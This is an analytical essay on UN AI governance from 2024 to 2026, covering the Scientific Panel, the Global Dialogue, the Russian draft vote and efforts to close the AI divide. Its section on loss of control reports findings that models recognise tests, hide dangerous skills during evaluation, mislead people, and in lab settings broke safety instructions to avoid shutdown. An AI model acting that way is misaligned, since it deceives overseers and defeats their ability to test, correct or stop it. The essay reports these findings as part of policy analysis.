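The Compact promised a scientific panel and a global dialogue but left their membership, timetable and powers to be decided later. Governments settled those questions by consensus in August 2025, but fifteen months later they split 79 to 57 over a Russian draft on supporting the two bodies. In between, the Scientific Panel reported that there is no scientific guarantee of human control over AI agents, and that most countries depend on systems they can neither build nor inspect.

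### What resolution 79/325 asks of the panel and the dialogue

The UN General Assembly's resolution 79/325, *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (2025), sets the Scientific Panel's membership at 40. Members serve for three years in a personal capacity. No more than two may share a nationality or affiliation, none may work for the UN, and all must disclose conflicts of interest. One co-chair comes from a developed country and the other from a developing one. The panel publishes an annual summary report on the "opportunities, risks and impacts" of AI and presents it at the Global Dialogue.

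The Assembly also limited what the panel's members can do. They assess existing research, so they depend on what companies and outside scientists publish, and the resolution gives them no right to examine a model before its release. Their reports must be "policy-relevant but non-prescriptive", so they can describe a danger but cannot tell governments how to respond. But they may issue thematic briefs between annual reports whenever they think it necessary, and could use one to warn governments of a sudden danger. This restores part of the early-warning role that negotiators cut from the Compact in May 2024.

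The limit on military subjects grew tighter during the negotiations. In June 2025 the United Nations' *Terms of Reference and Modalities for the Establishment and Functioning* (2025) noted only that the Compact's commitments belong to the non-military domain. The United Nations draft of 17 July extended the limit to all activities of the panel and the dialogue. A year later the panel wrote that malicious use of chemical and biological technology fell outside its mandate where it concerned the military.

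The Assembly tied the Global Dialogue much more closely to development than it did the panel. The dialogue's stated purpose is to help AI contribute to the SDGs and to close digital divides between and within countries. Under that purpose, the Assembly listed seven topics:

1. safe, secure and trustworthy AI systems;
2. gaps in capacity, including access to AI applications and skills in high-performance computing;
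3. the social, economic, ethical, cultural, linguistic and technical implications of AI;
4. the compatibility of different approaches to governance;
5. human rights;
6. transparency, accountability and robust human oversight;
7. open-source software, open data and open AI models.

A diplomat who wanted to discuss loss of control could do so under safe systems or human oversight. The list of topics is also open-ended, and each year's co-chairs choose the main ones. But the meeting exists to serve the SDGs. The panel's mandate covers risks alongside opportunities and doesn't include the SDGs, so its members can give severe risk as much attention as they think the evidence deserves.

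The dialogue lasts up to two days a year. It took place alongside the ITU's AI for Good summit in 2026 and will accompany a UN forum on science and technology for the SDGs in 2027. The co-chairs of the 2027 meeting must also consult governments and agree on "common understandings" about priorities for governing AI, to contribute to the review of the Compact that begins later that year. The Assembly may decide in that review whether the panel and the dialogue continue, so governments have good reason to care who shapes the discussion beforehand.

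### The AGI report and the call for red lines

In 2025, two groups outside the negotiations tried to put severe risks from AI directly before the Assembly. The first was an expert panel convened by the Council of Presidents of the General Assembly, an association of the Assembly's former presidents. Jerome Glenn, a futures researcher, chaired the panel, and its members included the computer scientists Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell, and Jaan Tallinn, who had also served on the Advisory Body.

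*Governance of the Transition to Artificial General Intelligence*, a report published in May 2025, dealt with AI that could match people across most intellectual work. It warned of irreversible consequences, new weapons of mass destruction and threats to human existence, but also of global inequality and of losing the benefits such systems could bring. It asked the UN General Assembly to hold a special session on the subject and to consider an early-warning observatory, an international certification system, a framework convention and a feasibility study for a UN agency.

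Former presidents can advise, but only member states can put a draft to the Assembly. When governments adopted resolution 79/325 three months later, they included none of the four measures. The panel they created can monitor some of what an observatory would have monitored, but its focus is broader.

The second attempt, the Global Call for AI Red Lines, drew more attention. The Filipino journalist and Nobel laureate Maria Ressa announced it on 22 September 2025, at the opening of the Assembly's high-level week. More than 200 public figures and over 70 organisations had signed it. The signatories wanted governments to agree by the end of 2026 on limits that no AI developer or user may cross, and on ways to enforce them. The organisers' examples included AI control of nuclear weapons, systems that copy themselves without permission, and systems that people cannot switch off.

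Three days later governments formally launched the Global Dialogue, as IISD's *UN Drives Global Cooperation on AI Governance* (2025) reports. Its seven topics, which governments had fixed in August, did not include the red lines. The campaign still gained influential supporters inside the UN. Ressa and Bengio, who had signed the call, became co-chairs of the Scientific Panel, and Guterres made red lines one of his priorities at the Geneva meeting. But by early December 2026, the autumn's debates gave little reason to expect a global agreement before the deadline.

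### Why the United States opposed the panel

More than 2,600 people applied for the Scientific Panel's 40 seats. The ITU, UNESCO and the UN's digital technology office reviewed the candidates, and Guterres sent a list to the Assembly. The United States asked for a recorded vote, according to the United Nations' *General Assembly Appoints Artificial Intelligence Panel, Names Joint Inspection Unit Members*. On 12 February 2026 the Assembly approved the list by 117 votes to 2, with the United States and Paraguay opposed. Tunisia and Ukraine abstained, and about 70 members did not vote. Ukraine objected to one person on the list, the Russian AI governance expert Andrei Neznamov.

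The American diplomat Lauren Lovelace opposed the panel, calling it a "significant overreach" of the UN's mandate and competence and criticising the selection process as opaque, AP reported. She said her government would not cede authority over AI to international bodies that authoritarian regimes might influence. Instead, it intended to speed up American innovation and work with "like-minded nations".

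Choosing the panel differently could meet the objection to the selection process. The objection about authority would rule out almost any UN body on AI, but it fits this one poorly, because governments cede no authority to a panel that may not make recommendations. An American official could reply that reports shape what governments later negotiate, and the planned talks on "common understandings" give that reply some support. America's allies in Europe and Asia evidently found the risk acceptable, since they voted for the list along with China and Russia.

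Lovelace's reported complaint was about who would decide, and had little to do with the UN's criteria for success. She did not dispute that AI should serve development, or argue that the panel would exaggerate the dangers.

### The preliminary report of July 2026

The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (2026) published its preliminary report on 1 July, after first meeting in March. The members arranged their findings in seven domains:

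1. AI science, advances and trajectories;
2. uses in science, health, education and agriculture;
3. economic implications;
4. security, systems and the environment;
5. human rights, information and democracy;
6. cultural and individual flourishing, autonomy and child safety;
7. management, governance and reliability.

Loss of control has no domain of its own. The members dealt with it partly under security, in a chapter that also covers data centres' energy and water use, and partly in a separate discussion of AI agents.

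Like the Advisory Body's report, the text represents broad agreement, and no member has to endorse every point. According to a United Nations transcript, Ressa told reporters that 40 people from very different backgrounds do not drift towards the most alarming claim. She called the result "the floor of our concern, not the ceiling". Broad agreement makes the warnings more credible than the same words from a campaign group, but any member with a stronger view had to leave it out.

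### Unequal access and concentrated computing power

American institutions produced 59 notable AI models in 2025, Chinese institutions 35, and those in the rest of the world 13. Private companies produced 91 per cent of the total. The United States had 75 per cent of the computing power in the 500 largest known AI clusters, and China had 15 per cent. The cluster figures are a better baseline than the supercomputer ranking the Advisory Body had used, because they count machines built for AI, but they leave out clusters that their owners have kept secret.

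The chip supply chain is even more concentrated. ASML in the Netherlands makes the machines that print the most advanced chips, TSMC in Taiwan manufactures the chips, and Nvidia in the United States designs them. Each has at least 80 per cent of its market. Even a government with the money to build its own large AI cluster would therefore have to rely on all three.

The Scientific Panel argued that the AI divide is about influence as well as access. A country that uses foreign models and cloud services may gain useful tools while losing practical control over their standards, safeguards and how well they suit local needs. It may also lose its best engineers. Fewer than a third of developing countries have a national AI strategy. Even in most rich countries, governments lack the technical staff to keep up with the technology.

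Access alone does not guarantee a benefit either. In India, AI has helped screen more than 600,000 people for diabetic retinopathy, an eye disease that can cause blindness. The screening helped patients because clinics were already there to treat them. In a district without eye doctors, a similar tool would identify patients whom no one there could treat.

Language is another barrier. People speak more than 7,000 languages, but developers train and test their models for only a small fraction of them. In Tigrinya, which 7 to 9 million people speak in Eritrea and northern Ethiopia, machine translation has turned "intravenous antibiotics" into "intravenous insecticides", an error that could seriously harm a patient.

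The same neglect weakens safeguards. Models produce unsafe answers more often in languages with little training data than in English. Filters designed around American or European habits may also miss mobile money fraud conducted in an East African language. Work on local data and testing could therefore reduce both inequality and risk.

Open-weight models, which anyone can download and adapt, present a harder choice. A hospital can run one on its own computers without sending patients' records abroad, and the developer cannot later cut off access. But users can remove the safeguards, as they can with the open models that governments promoted in the Compact. The Scientific Panel's members wanted this safety gap closed before open models become capable enough that they could threaten national infrastructure, but did not say how to close it.

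### Loss of control, misuse and weak safeguards

The members went much further on loss of control than the Compact or either of the 2024 resolutions. They wrote that reliable methods for keeping control of highly autonomous systems are lacking, that the risk of losing control of one or more AI agents "grows significantly" as people give them more freedom to act, and that current oversight cannot adequately manage this risk.

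Their argument starts with testing, which developers rely on to learn whether a system is safe. Leading models increasingly recognise when they are being tested, and a model may also mislead people about what it knows, plans or can do. A model that can do both can behave well or hide a dangerous skill during the test and act differently afterwards. A good result is then much weaker evidence of safety than it appears.

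The members had some evidence for this worry. In laboratory settings, AI systems have violated their safety instructions in order to avoid being shut down. These experiments show that the behaviour can occur, but not how often it would occur in ordinary use. The members did not put a probability or date on a catastrophe.

They also described how the danger could grow quickly. AI developers reportedly use AI to write 75 per cent of their new code. In one set of research-engineering tasks, AI agents outperformed human researchers on work lasting up to two hours, but their success rate fell on eight-hour tasks. If AI helps build better AI, progress could accelerate, and people would find it harder to control systems that might eventually outsmart them. The members treated their figures as a minimum because capabilities had improved since the figures were published.

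Misuse is better documented, especially in computer security. The members devoted a long box to Anthropic's model Mythos and to how AI models in general have become better at hacking. One model found a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security. With AI help, Firefox's developers fixed 423 security bugs in April 2026, compared with 20 to 30 in a typical month of 2025. The same skill helps both attackers and defenders, so much of its effect on security depends on who gets it first and how quickly defenders can fix the flaws they find.

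The members were more cautious about biological and chemical weapons. Studies suggest that AI is steadily lowering the expertise needed to develop a dangerous biological agent, but the members wrote that the extent of the risk remains poorly understood, and they listed it among the gaps in the evidence.

Safeguards lag behind capabilities partly because companies largely design the tests of their own systems. They also decide when a model is too dangerous to release, and governments mostly see only the results that developers choose to share. The Scientific Panel contrasted this with medicines and aircraft, which outsiders check before the public relies on them. Governments can choose from more than 40 types of governance instrument, but these rarely include any measure of whether they work.

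This leaves policymakers with what the members called an evidence dilemma. Governments that wait for proof of a danger may be too late to prevent it, but if they act before the proof exists, they may choose the wrong rule. The Advisory Body described the same problem in 2024 and left it to later monitoring. The Scientific Panel now does that monitoring, and its first finding on the subject was that the tools for it are inadequate.

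### How much space each subject gets

The main text of the preliminary report has roughly 15,000 words. A rough count gives the following shares for the subjects most relevant here.

| Subject | Approximate share of the main text |
|---|---|
| Unequal access, concentration of AI and neglected languages | 15 to 20 per cent |
| Disinformation, deepfakes and persuasion | 10 per cent |
| Weak testing, safeguards and governance | 10 per cent |
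| Misuse in cyberattacks, fraud or biological weapons | 7 per cent |
| Loss of control, including deception and resistance to shutdown | 3 per cent, or 5 to 6 per cent with human oversight of agents |

Loss of control takes up a small share of the words, but this is a poor guide to its importance. The panel must summarise existing research, and researchers have published far more about present inequality than about systems that escape control. The members also gave loss of control a prominent place in their executive summary. One of the three headline findings Ressa gave the press was that "control is not guaranteed"; the others were the pace of progress and the concentration of power.

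The plans for further work are less encouraging to anyone worried about severe risk. The members listed possible thematic briefs on the environment, child safety, the effectiveness of governance instruments, and uses of AI in fields such as space, law and finance. The list, which they said was not complete, included nothing on loss of control or catastrophic misuse. Their first full report is due in 2027.

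Readers have already drawn different lessons from the report, each supported by parts of it. Bengio told the United Nations (2026) that science cannot currently guarantee that AI will not cause catastrophic harm, "either on its own or due to malicious users". Fudan University's *First Report of the UN Independent International Scientific Panel on AI Released* (2026), a commentary from Shanghai, praised the panel's members for placing the global South at the centre of governance, called for shared public computing power and mentioned loss of control only briefly.

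### Should the panel have made recommendations?

At the launch, journalists pressed the co-chairs on why the panel had said nothing about policy. The American government had just restored public access to two advanced Anthropic models that it had forced off the market, and an Al Jazeera reporter asked why the panel had not proposed an international body to examine models before release. An AFP reporter compared the panel with the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, whose scientists had described a problem for decades without getting governments to solve it.

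Bengio answered that recommendations would make the work "very politicized" and damage the panel's ability to provide evidence. He pointed to the political wrangling over the climate panel's summaries and said the Global Dialogue existed so that governments could debate what to do. Ressa added that a report without prescriptions can be used in Washington, Beijing and Manila.

The division makes sense as long as governments use the dialogue to turn the panel's findings into policy, but they gave it two days a year and no power to decide anything. If they did not use it this way, the panel's restraint would do little beyond protecting the quality of its evidence.

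Bengio also connected the AI divide with the danger from advanced systems, two concerns that UN texts tend to handle separately. He said that if AI soon stops improving, poorer countries can catch up with the leaders fairly quickly, and power will be less concentrated. If it keeps improving exponentially, the gap will probably widen, and the leaders will gain economic and military power over everyone else. The divide and the danger would then grow together, and guaranteeing a minimum level of access would not be enough to prevent either.

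### The Geneva meeting of 6 and 7 July

Ambassadors Egriselda López of El Salvador and Rein Tammsaar of Estonia co-chaired the first Global Dialogue. Before it opened, they spoke to UN News reporter Kawamori for *Global push for AI governance amid warnings of ‘catastrophic harm’*. López said some countries have strong infrastructure and research, while others still struggle with connectivity. Tammsaar said developing countries feared that AI would advance too fast for them to catch up. He also warned that in the wrong hands AI could be used for coercion, propaganda and attacks on democratic institutions.

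Similar concerns had come up in New York on 19 June, when the panel's co-chairs briefed the General Assembly. Bengio recalled that member states asked many questions about the AI divide, the concentration of power and national sovereignty. He thought most countries, including many rich ones, could do nothing about this on their own.

At the meeting, Guterres set out four priorities: safety, red lines, capacity and transparency, according to IISD (2026). Three concern risk or accountability more than development. When he introduced the panel's findings a week earlier, he had started with the benefits. He said that AI, if used well, could be the most powerful engine for development, and then told governments not to wait before making shared rules (United Nations, *Press Conference with the Co-Chairs of the Independent Scientific Panel*, 2026).

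Participants in Geneva emphasised science-based cooperation as a way to address trust, equity and access. The Assembly had not asked them to negotiate a declaration. Under resolution 79/325, the co-chairs write a summary in their own name, which commits no government. Guterres could therefore put red lines on the list without any state having to accept or reject them. Governments will face that choice more directly at the second meeting, due in New York in May 2027, where the co-chairs must seek common understandings.

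### The United States and China in the Security Council

The Security Council returned to AI in September 2026, and the two leading AI powers, the United States and China, took opposite positions. According to the Russian technology site CNews, the American representative firmly opposed global governance of AI development and objected to passing responsibility to international organisations. China's representatives called for restrictions on AI and close cooperation on safety. The Chinese ambassador, Fu Cong, said the opposing view served attempts by some major powers to keep their technological lead through monopoly and "digital hegemony".

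President Donald Trump told the UN that the United States was well ahead of China and everyone else in AI and intended to stay ahead. This differed sharply from the American approach in March 2024, when US diplomats gathered more than 120 sponsors for a resolution on sharing the benefits of AI.

China's position had changed less. In the Council's first debate on AI, in July 2023, China's ambassador had called for human control and equal access, and had accused certain developed countries of obstructing others. Chinese diplomats present safety and development as parts of the same policy, and both suit China's interest in having fewer American restrictions on technology. This mixed motive gives American officials a reason to distrust China's safety proposals, though it does not make the proposals wrong.

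The Council also continued to hear about narrower dangers. In late November, Microsoft executive Frederick Humphries told members that attackers now typically need less than 24 hours to turn a newly discovered software weakness into a working attack, according to a related-news link in EconoTimes' *UN committee approves AI governance draft after divided vote* (2026). States can discuss such threats without settling whether the UN should govern AI.

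### The November vote on the Russian draft

Russia's draft came before the Second Committee on 24 November. Its title referred to support for the functioning of the Scientific Panel and the Global Dialogue, which nearly every government had helped to create. TASS reported that Belarus, Burkina Faso, North Korea and Nicaragua co-sponsored the 13-paragraph text. It affirmed the UN's central role in discussing civilian AI and called for respect for human rights throughout the life of an AI system.

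The draft also contained more pointed language. *Russia Challenges Western Grip on AI with UN Initiative* (2026), from the Russian state news outlet Sputnik, describes it as opposing the monopolisation of AI by a small group of countries and corporations and calling for wider access for developing nations. The Scientific Panel had reported the same concentration as a finding four months earlier, but Russia was asking states to take a position against it.

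The committee approved the text by 79 votes to 57, so fewer than half of the UN's members supported it. EconoTimes, citing the UN's press release, reports 47 abstentions, while Russian outlets report 42. According to TASS, Brazil, China, Egypt, India, Iran and Qatar were among those in favour. The plenary was due to take up the text in December.

Delegations gave several kinds of reason for their positions, as EconoTimes reports them:

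| State or group | Position | Reason | Main subject of the dispute |
|---|---|---|---|
| European Union, represented by Ireland | Against | The draft departed from an earlier commitment and tried to influence a separate digital policy process too soon | Procedure |
| Canada, with Australia and New Zealand | Against | Mainly procedural concerns | Procedure |
| United States | Against | The draft favoured particular technologies and approaches | Content |
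| Mexico | In favour | States should respect the mandates the Assembly had already given the panel and the dialogue | Procedure |
| Zambia | Abstained | Poorer countries had no secured resources for taking part in the second dialogue | Means of reaching the goal |

The EU's "separate process" is probably the 2027 review of the Compact. If so, the EU was objecting that Russia wanted to settle part of that review in advance through a resolution on another subject. Russia's delegate denied that the text created duplicate processes. His colleague Dmitry Chumakov told Sputnik that Western countries were using pretexts to delay decisions, especially on technology sharing and development assistance.

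There is some evidence against Chumakov's account. Most of the countries he criticised had accepted technology transfer and wider access, at least on voluntary terms, in the two resolutions of 2024 and in the Compact, and had agreed to create the panel and the dialogue. Their opposition to this draft does not show that they had given up those goals. Some may have been unwilling to back a Russian text while Russia was at war with Ukraine, although none gave that reason in the reported statements.

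Still, procedure mattered, because whoever frames the 2027 review can influence whether it concentrates on access, safety, human rights or the role of companies. The American objection also went beyond procedure. CNews reports that several Western states disliked the principle of open technology exchange, which may be what the American delegate meant by favouring particular approaches. On that point, the two sides did disagree about how far a commitment to access should go.

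The breakdown of consensus extended well beyond AI. The Second Committee approved 13 texts in that round and put 12 of them to a recorded vote. The United States opposed one of the 12, on sand and dust storms, because it mentioned meetings in Tehran. A divided vote in the committee is therefore weaker evidence of disagreement over AI than it would have been in early 2024, when a government that called for a vote would have stood out.

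EconoTimes reported that delegations argued about process, technology and money. It reported no delegation opposing the draft for neglecting catastrophic risk or loss of control, although the Scientific Panel had warned about both in July, and none arguing that safety should come before development.

Zambia's abstention is the hardest to dismiss as geopolitics. Zambian and Swedish diplomats had led the negotiations on the Compact, and Zambia had voted with other developing countries against the Western amendments of November 2024. This time its objection was practical, since a poor country gains little from a resolution affirming its right to attend the second Global Dialogue if it cannot pay to send its experts.

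## What has been delivered by 2026, and how to tell whether the AI divide is closing

Zambia's complaint about money applies to most government promises on AI. By late November 2026, a UN-supported network linked 27 centres for AI training and research, but the fund that Guterres wanted for the poorest countries was still a proposal. Internet access had improved, but it is harder to tell whether the AI divide was closing, because governments promised to close it without choosing how to measure it, and the obvious measures can lead to opposite conclusions.

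### Three ways to measure a divide

Suppose a rich country has 100 units of compute and a poor one has 1. Some years later the rich country has 1,000 and the poor one has 20.

| Measure | Before | After | Is the divide closing? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ratio of rich to poor | 100 | 50 | Yes |
| Absolute gap | 99 units | 980 units | No |
| Poor country against a floor of 10 units | Below | Above | Yes |

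The ratio halved because the poor country's compute grew twentyfold while the rich country's grew only tenfold. But the absolute gap widened, because the rich country added 900 units and the poor one added 19. To keep that gap from growing, the poor country would have had to reach 901 units.

A widening absolute gap therefore doesn't prove that a poor country is failing, because the country may still be catching up in relative terms. If both countries kept multiplying their compute at these rates, the gap would widen in each of the first six periods and vanish in the seventh, though no country could sustain such growth for that long.

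A floor has the opposite weakness, since it ignores the rich country. If the rich country had reached 10,000 units, the ratio would have risen to 500, but the poor country would still have passed the floor. Someone also has to decide where to set the floor and when to raise it, because equipment that can adapt a useful model one year may be too weak a few years later. All three measures work better when calculated per person, since 20 units go much further among 2 million people than among 200 million.

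The UN's own phrases point to different measures.

| Phrase | Where it appears | Measure it supports |
|---|---|---|
| "Equal opportunities" in designing and using AI | Resolution 78/311 | Ratio, because equality means a ratio of one |
| At risk of "falling further behind" | Guterres's 2025 financing report | Absolute gap, most naturally |
| "A floor under the AI divide" | The Advisory Body's report, and later Guterres | Floor |
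| "No one will be left behind" | 2030 Agenda | Floor |
| "Close all digital divides" | The Compact's first objective | Ratio and absolute gap, but only at the end point, where both disappear |
| "Bridge" the AI divide | Both 2024 resolutions and the Compact | None clearly |

Governments most often promise to "bridge" the AI divide, which is the least definite of the terms they use. Bridging a gap doesn't require narrowing it, so a government could say it had kept the promise once its citizens could use foreign AI services. In paragraph 61 of the Compact, which the ITU reproduces, governments use the word alongside access to AI applications and skills in high-performance computing. That fits a goal of providing a minimum level of access and skills better than a goal of catching up with the leaders.

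No UN text on AI has a target comparable to SDG target 10.1, which calls for the incomes of the poorest 40 per cent of each country's people to grow faster than the national average. Anyone with two household surveys can check whether a country is meeting that target. An equivalent for AI would be for compute in the least developed countries to grow faster than the world total.

The right measure depends on why a country wants AI. For a clinic that needs software to read X-rays, a minimum level of access is enough, because the clinic does not benefit if a laboratory in California falls behind. Relative position matters more for bargaining power. A government that wants to influence how companies design AI, or to defend itself against a stronger neighbour, can exceed any fixed minimum and still fall behind other countries.

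### Who is online

The ITU estimates that 6.3 billion people, 76 per cent of the world's population, use the internet in 2026 and 2 billion do not (IT-Online, *Despite 6,3bn people online, digital divides persist*, 2026). Large differences remain between rich and poor countries.

| ITU estimate for 2026 | High-income countries | Low-income countries | Ratio | Absolute gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People using the internet | 93 per cent | 32 per cent | 2.9 | 61 points |
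| People within reach of a 5G network | 86 per cent | 4 per cent | 21.5 | 82 points |
| Monthly data per mobile broadband subscription | 20 GB | 3.4 GB | 5.9 | 16.6 GB |

Internet use in rich countries can't rise much above 93 per cent, so almost any progress in poor countries narrows both the ratio and the absolute gap. Compute and the quantity of data people use have no such limit. Success in connecting people is therefore a poor guide to what will happen with the rest of the AI divide, even though the UN often discusses the two together.

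Comparisons over time need care because the ITU revises its estimates. In the Compact, governments counted 2.6 billion people offline. The ITU (2025) later put the figure for 2024 at 2.3 billion, so about half of the apparent fall from 2.6 billion to 2 billion comes from better counting. TV Technology's *ITU* (2025) covered the previous edition, in which only 23 per cent of people in low-income countries were online. Revisions probably also explain much of the rise to 32 per cent, which would be extraordinary in one year.

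Even Guterres used an old number when he told an audience in Shanghai in July 2026 that one third of humanity was still offline. The ITU's latest estimate at the time was about a quarter.

The number of people online rose by roughly 200 million in the latest year. To connect the remaining 2 billion by 2030, governments and companies would have to bring about 500 million people online each year, before allowing for population growth. At least a 3G network is within reach of 97 per cent of people, so coverage is no longer the main obstacle. Many of those within reach lack a phone, the skills or the money to go online. In low-income countries, 57 per cent of people aged 10 and over own a mobile phone.

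In 2026, subscription prices in landlocked developing countries and small island states met a widely used affordability target of 2 per cent of national income per person for the first time. But this target is based on average income. The Compact's first draft had used the income of the poorest 40 per cent, for whom the same subscription takes a much larger share of income.

The divide in newer networks has not narrowed. Between the two editions, 5G coverage rose from 84 to 86 per cent in high-income countries and stayed at 4 per cent in low-income ones, so both the ratio and the gap grew slightly.

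The ITU's annual assessment covers networks, phones, prices, skills and internet traffic. It doesn't count how many people use AI, but its figures on internet use set an upper limit. If 32 per cent of people in low-income countries are online, no more than about a third of the population there can be using an online AI service themselves, though others may benefit through a nurse or farm adviser who uses one.

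### Computing power and languages

The Scientific Panel found that the United States and China hold about 90 per cent of the computing power in the largest known AI clusters, which leaves about a tenth for all other countries. Someone would have to repeat the count for another year, using the same method, to show whether that share is rising. Even if it stayed at a tenth, those countries could end up with several times more computing power, because the total is growing so fast.

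Researchers and developers across Africa's 54 countries have access to fewer than 1,000 graphics processing units, or about 18 per country. Mills (2026), in *UN Pushes AI Governance as China Courts Developing Nations*, takes this figure from Amandeep Singh Gill, the UN's envoy for digital technology, but doesn't say when or how the processors were counted. The figure would be a more useful baseline if it were clear whether it includes chips that Africans rent from data centres abroad. A researcher in Nairobi can train a small model on a rented machine in Frankfurt, but the owner can raise the price or close her account.

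Language is easier to measure, because testers can give the same task to the same system in two languages. A September 2026 Gates Foundation report, cited in Khaleej Times' *61% of the world's venture capital now goes to AI* (2026), put the error rate of leading speech-recognition systems below 6 per cent for English and above 60 per cent for Yoruba, which tens of millions of people speak, mostly in Nigeria. A Yoruba-speaking farmer with a good phone and a cheap connection would count as online in every ITU table, but a voice service would still get most of his words wrong.

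The Scientific Panel's members addressed this difference between having AI and benefiting from it in a November 2026 brief on capacity-building. According to UN Innovation Network's *Thematic Brief on AI Capacity-Building*, the members found that figures on compute, models and training give only a partial picture. They pointed to test sets that native speakers help to write, which a country can use to check how well a system works in its own languages. The same tests could reveal the weak safeguards that the members had reported in July for languages with little training data.

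They added that a country can gain AI capacity without building the most advanced models. Some applications for specific tasks in health and agriculture have already brought documented benefits. This supports making a minimum level of AI capacity a development goal, because a country can reach it without matching the leaders, but it doesn't resolve the concern about bargaining power.

### The missing fund

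In a July 2025 report to the United Nations, Guterres set out his plan to fund AI capacity. Under the plan, grants have to come first, because private investors can't expect a return that justifies the risk in the countries with the least AI, where power is unreliable, engineers are few and the digital economy is small. Loans and private capital may follow once a country has basic equipment and skills. Guterres estimated that a fund of $1 billion to $3 billion could help a group of countries reach that point in two to four years.

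Guterres had reviewed what others were already offering and found many announcements with no identified source of money. The largest in Africa was a $60 billion fund, which a summit in Rwanda had resolved in early 2025 to create. Even if the fund reached all 54 African countries, the recent announcements might provide nothing for 48 vulnerable states elsewhere, ten of which are among the least developed. Guterres also listed the European Union's plan to invest 200 billion euros in AI. Most of that money is for Europe's own industry, so it would probably widen the gap between Europe and the poorest countries.

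His ideas for raising money were all voluntary:

- **Contributions on digital transactions.** Large technology platforms would donate between 0.01 and 0.05 per cent of the value of certain sales. To raise $1 billion, they would need $2 trillion of transactions at the higher rate and $10 trillion at the lower one.
- **AI development bonds.** Donor governments would make binding pledges over many years, and investors would buy bonds against those pledges. The fund could then spend the money at once. Vaccine programmes have used this method, but it brings forward money that donors have already promised and doesn't replace the promise.
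- **Debt swaps.** A creditor would cancel part of a poor country's debt if the country spent an equivalent sum on AI skills, equipment and institutions. This would help only countries with creditors willing to give up repayment, and it might draw money away from schools or clinics.

Guterres compared the first idea to a charge on airline tickets, which has raised over $2.5 billion for global health since 2006, or about $130 million a year. Passengers must pay the airline charge in countries that impose it, whereas technology companies could decline to join his scheme or could leave it later.

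United Nations' *Objective 5.9* marks the first milestone of the financing commitment "Completed", so the commitment has succeeded by the measure UN officials use to track the Compact. That milestone was the submission of Guterres's report. Officials can count a report easily and on time, but a poor country gets nothing from it until someone contributes.

In July 2026 Guterres told the Global Dialogue that he would "shortly" send the General Assembly his recommendations for the fund. He said private investment in AI infrastructure had reached nearly $500 billion the year before, and called public investment in developing countries' AI capacity "a rounding error" by comparison, according to the United Nations' *Secretary-General, at First Global Dialogue on Artificial Intelligence, Stresses Safety, Human Rights*. His $3 billion target is about 0.6 per cent of that private investment. He named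 no donor and no sum received, either there or in Shanghai eleven days later. On 23 November, at an AI safety summit in Barbados, he still described the fund as something he had proposed, according to WAM's *UN chief urges global AI safety framework as risks outpace safeguards* (2026).

Meanwhile, governments had left $1.57 billion in regular-budget dues to the United Nations unpaid at the end of 2025, more than half of the target for the AI fund. Guterres warned that the organisation could run out of cash as early as July 2026, according to the United Nations' *Fifth Committee (Administrative and Budgetary) Approves Five Texts, Defers Action* (2026).

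A UN rule makes the shortage worse by requiring the organisation to credit unspent money to member states, even when the money went unspent because states never paid it. If states owe 100 and pay only 80, the UN can't spend the missing 20, but it may still have to deduct 20 from what it asks for later. In March 2026 the budget committee postponed a decision on suspending this rule.

An AI fund would hold donors' money separately, so the UN's funding shortage wouldn't directly reduce it. But the shortage weakens the case for having the UN run such a fund, and donors that are behind on their compulsory payments are unlikely to give much voluntarily.

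### What the UN has delivered

The capacity network has made more progress than the fund, perhaps because governments nominate existing centres for it. It began on 5 July 2026, the day before the Global Dialogue opened. According to Fudan University, members came from 19 countries and organisations, and signatories at the ceremony included Brazil, Ethiopia, Germany, India, Kenya, Saudi Arabia, Vietnam and the African Union. They plan shared courses, open computing and data, and academic exchanges. By November the network had grown to 27 centres in five regions.

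This is close to what the Advisory Body recommended in 2024, and it took nearly two years to set up. The number of centres shows that governments are willing to take part, but not whether any team without hardware has borrowed computing time from them. Better measures would be the hours of computing time lent, the number of models adapted for local use, and the number of trained officials still working in government a few years later.

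In July the ITU announced a second scheme, the AI for Good Lab, to help countries with AI policy, skills and shared infrastructure. According to AI for Good (2026), it builds on pilot activities in ten countries: Cameroon, India, Mozambique, Nepal, Peru, Tanzania, the United Arab Emirates, Uzbekistan, Zambia and Zimbabwe. Four (Mozambique, Nepal, Tanzania and Zambia) were among the least developed countries at the time, while the United Arab Emirates is rich and has built large AI models. Pilots in varied places can be more informative than pilots only in poor ones, but the list doesn't follow the rule of reaching the furthest behind first. The announcement included no budget.

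Agencies can also make delivery look better by counting the wrong thing. In his 2025 report, Guterres wrote that over 87 per cent of graduates of a German training programme had "implemented national AI strategies within 18 months". A single official can't implement a national strategy, and Guterres didn't explain what the graduates had done.

The proposed fund could run into the same difficulty. Guterres suggested releasing some grants only when a country reached agreed milestones, as the Global Fund to Fight AIDS, Tuberculosis and Malaria does. In 2024, 84 per cent of the least developed countries had no national AI strategy. Publishing one would be among the easiest milestones to reach, but it would do little good unless the country had the staff and equipment to carry it out. He also wanted a yearly public report on changes in AI capability and use and their effects on development, which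 would be a much better test, though harder to pass.

### China's cooperation organisation

China opened another channel in July 2026 by launching the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO) in Shanghai. Mills reports that 29 countries, mostly low- and middle-income, have signed on, and that WAICO emphasizes technology transfer and development. Mills presents it as a rival to the UN that is attracting poorer countries faster than UN institutions can reach them.

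The comparison with the UN is only partly fair. Signatures are a weak measure of delivery for both WAICO and the UN's network, and Mills gives no figures for money or computing power. Every UN member can already attend the Global Dialogue.

Guterres treated the new organisation as a partner. At its launch, he called it the "natural development" of the AI governance initiative President Xi Jinping announced in 2023, according to the United Nations' *Secretary-General* (2026). He praised China's open-source strategy and asked for models that developing countries can adapt, computing power they can afford, and training.

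China is also working inside the UN's network. A centre at Fudan University prepared the network with institutions from Senegal, India and other countries, and led the work on its interim secretariat and detailed rules. Xinhua's *China attends launch of global AI capacity development network* (2026) reports that the Chinese diplomat Shen Jian said at the launch that China supported AI governance within the UN framework. So China can help write the rules of the UN's network while building an organisation in which it has more influence.

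A poor country may be better off with two channels than one. A ministry could get a model and training from China while it waits for the UN's fund, and having an alternative might get it better terms from either side. The ministry risks building its services around one supplier's technology. Open models reduce that risk, but the ministry would still need engineers who understand them and machines to run them.

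The two channels could also make progress harder to measure. If the UN and WAICO both count the same course in the same country, their combined total will overstate what the country received. A common register of projects, with the amount of compute and the number of people trained, would prevent this. Guterres proposed something similar in 2025, a platform where funders would share plans and use the same measures of impact.

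### From access to development

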